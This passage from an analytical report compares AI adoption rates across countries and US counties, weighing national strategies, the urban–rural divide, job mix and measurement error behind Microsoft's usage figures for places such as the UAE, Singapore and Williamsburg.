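| Ireland | 2021 | 41.7% | 44.6% | 45% |
| New Zealand | 2025 | 37.6% | 40.5% | – |

New Zealand is the clearest counterexample. It published its first AI strategy in July 2025, later than any other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By then, according to Microsoft, 37.6% of its working-age people used AI, the seventh-highest share in the world.

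Finland did more than most countries to interest ordinary people in AI. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and a Finnish technology company launched *Elements of AI*, a free online course that aimed to teach the basics to 1% of the population. Finland's AI strategy is as old as the UAE's, yet Microsoft puts Finland's AI use at less than half the UAE's.

Microsoft's figures may understate AI use in Finland and Denmark. Eurostat's survey found slightly higher use in both countries than in Ireland. If the survey is right, Ireland is no longer an example of high use without a famous strategy, and Finland and Denmark are no longer evidence that good policy can fail. The survey doesn't cover New Zealand or Canada, so Microsoft's figures for them also remain in doubt.

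Saudi Arabia is a closer match for the UAE. It is also a Gulf monarchy with many foreign workers, nearly everyone there is online, and the government has treated AI as a national priority since creating a dedicated authority in 2019. Its AI user share in early 2025 was 36 percentage points lower than the UAE's. Saudi Arabia is poorer, with a GDP per head of about $32,000 compared with $49,000, but Spain has about the same income and a share of 39.7%.

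Saudi Arabia's share rose by about a third in a year, to 31.4% by the spring of 2026. That might be a delayed effect of policy, but the delay would be more than five years, and it would be hard to separate such a slow effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

The comparison shows that having a strategy, even an early and well-known one, isn't enough to produce a share like the UAE's, and that a country can reach the top ten without a strategy. It doesn't show that policy is useless, because a starting date is a crude measure of policy. One government's strategy may come with billions in funding, while another's may be only a published document.

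### Why the United States ranks low

Misra and colleagues noticed that people in the United States and Denmark use AI less than their countries' incomes would predict. They suggested that public attitudes, education, use at work or regulation might explain this, but tested none of these. Regulation seems the least likely explanation, because the United States has no general federal AI law that could discourage use.

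Microsoft later called the uneven use of AI between metropolitan and rural counties "part of the reason" for the low American rank. In early 2026, 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties used AI, compared with 16.2% in rural ones. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) adds that more than half of urban respondents thought AI was likely to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural ones.

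The gap in AI use between metropolitan and rural counties hardly affects the US ranking, because so few Americans live in rural counties. If every American had used AI at the metropolitan rate, the national share would have been 32.9% instead of 31.3%, and the United States would have ranked 19th that quarter instead of 21st.

Living near the companies that build AI doesn't seem to matter much either. *America’s new AI map shows something surprising* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts AI use at 34.1% in California, 35.4% in Texas and 35.9% in Utah. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, is among the top five states, but neighbouring Maryland ranks higher with far fewer of them.

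Surveys in Denmark and the United States find about twice as much AI use as Microsoft does. Microsoft's researchers call these two countries underperformers, but their method may simply underestimate AI use there, which would leave less to explain than the ranking suggests.

### The two leaders beside American cities

Singapore is a city and most people in the UAE live in one, so American cities make a fairer comparison than the whole United States. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated AI use in every American county in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*. They combined Microsoft's data for each county with the figures for neighbouring counties, the state's general level of AI use, the age of the population, and how urban the county is. The estimates depend mostly on the county's own data in large counties and almost entirely on the other information in small rural ones.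 They then adjusted for computers, phones and internet access, and scaled all the estimates so that they averaged Microsoft's national figure.

The table compares some of the results with national shares for the same quarter. The county and state figures come from Lichtenberg, Axios and Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Lichtenberg used an early version of the data, which differs from the final version by up to half a point.

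| Place | AI user share, Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|
| Williamsburg, Virginia | 73.2% |
| UAE | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 63.4% |
| Norway | 48.6% |
| District of Columbia | 40.6% |
| Washington metropolitan area | Almost 40% |
| United States | 31.3% |
| Pittsburgh metropolitan area | Just over 25% |
| West Virginia | 20.8% |

The District of Columbia, the central part of Washington, is entirely urban and has many lawyers, officials and consultants. Its share is 9.3 points above the national share but 23 points below Singapore's. If Singapore gains as much as the District does from being a city with many office jobs, this explains less than a third of Singapore's lead over the United States.

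The same assumption gives a different result for Norway. If Oslo were as far above the Norwegian average as the District of Columbia is above the American one, its share would be about 58% measuring the gap in percentage points, or 63% measuring it as a ratio. Singapore would be only slightly ahead of Oslo or level with it. The District may be an extreme case, but much of Singapore's lead over Norway could come from comparing a city with a country.

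The UAE's mix of jobs makes its high AI use harder to explain. Misra and colleagues found that AI use was higher in American counties with more professional services, information work, health care and finance, and lower in those with more construction, manufacturing, farming and mining. This held after they controlled for age, income and how urban the county was. The UAE has plenty of finance, but also an unusually large construction workforce.

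These comparisons depend on the American total being right, because the researchers scale the county figures to match it. If the true national share were 55%, as in the survey by Bick and colleagues, the same scaling would put the District of Columbia at 71%, above Microsoft's figure for Singapore. The 23-point gap could therefore be mostly due to an error in the American total. This doesn't show that the District is ahead, because a survey in Singapore might also find higher use than Microsoft does.

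Among the places in the table, only American college towns have rates of AI use comparable to the UAE's. Juan Lavista Ferres, who directs the Microsoft lab that produced the data, told Lichtenberg that Williamsburg, home to the College of William & Mary, would have ranked first in the world if it were a country. AI use averaged 28.6% in counties with a high proportion of people aged 18 to 24, compared with 20.3% in other counties. Part of this pattern comes from the model, which uses age to help estimate AI use in counties with little data.

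Williamsburg's 73.2% looks too high even for a college town. If students made up half of its working-age residents and all of them used AI, about 46% of the other half would still have to use it, a higher share than in the District of Columbia. Williamsburg has only about 16,000 residents, and its restored colonial district attracts many tourists. Misra and colleagues assign devices to counties by internet address and list tourism as one complication in their estimates, so visitors' laptops could be raising the figure. If Microsoft assigns devices to countries the same way, the effect on the UAE and Singapore would be weaker, because both have millions of residents.
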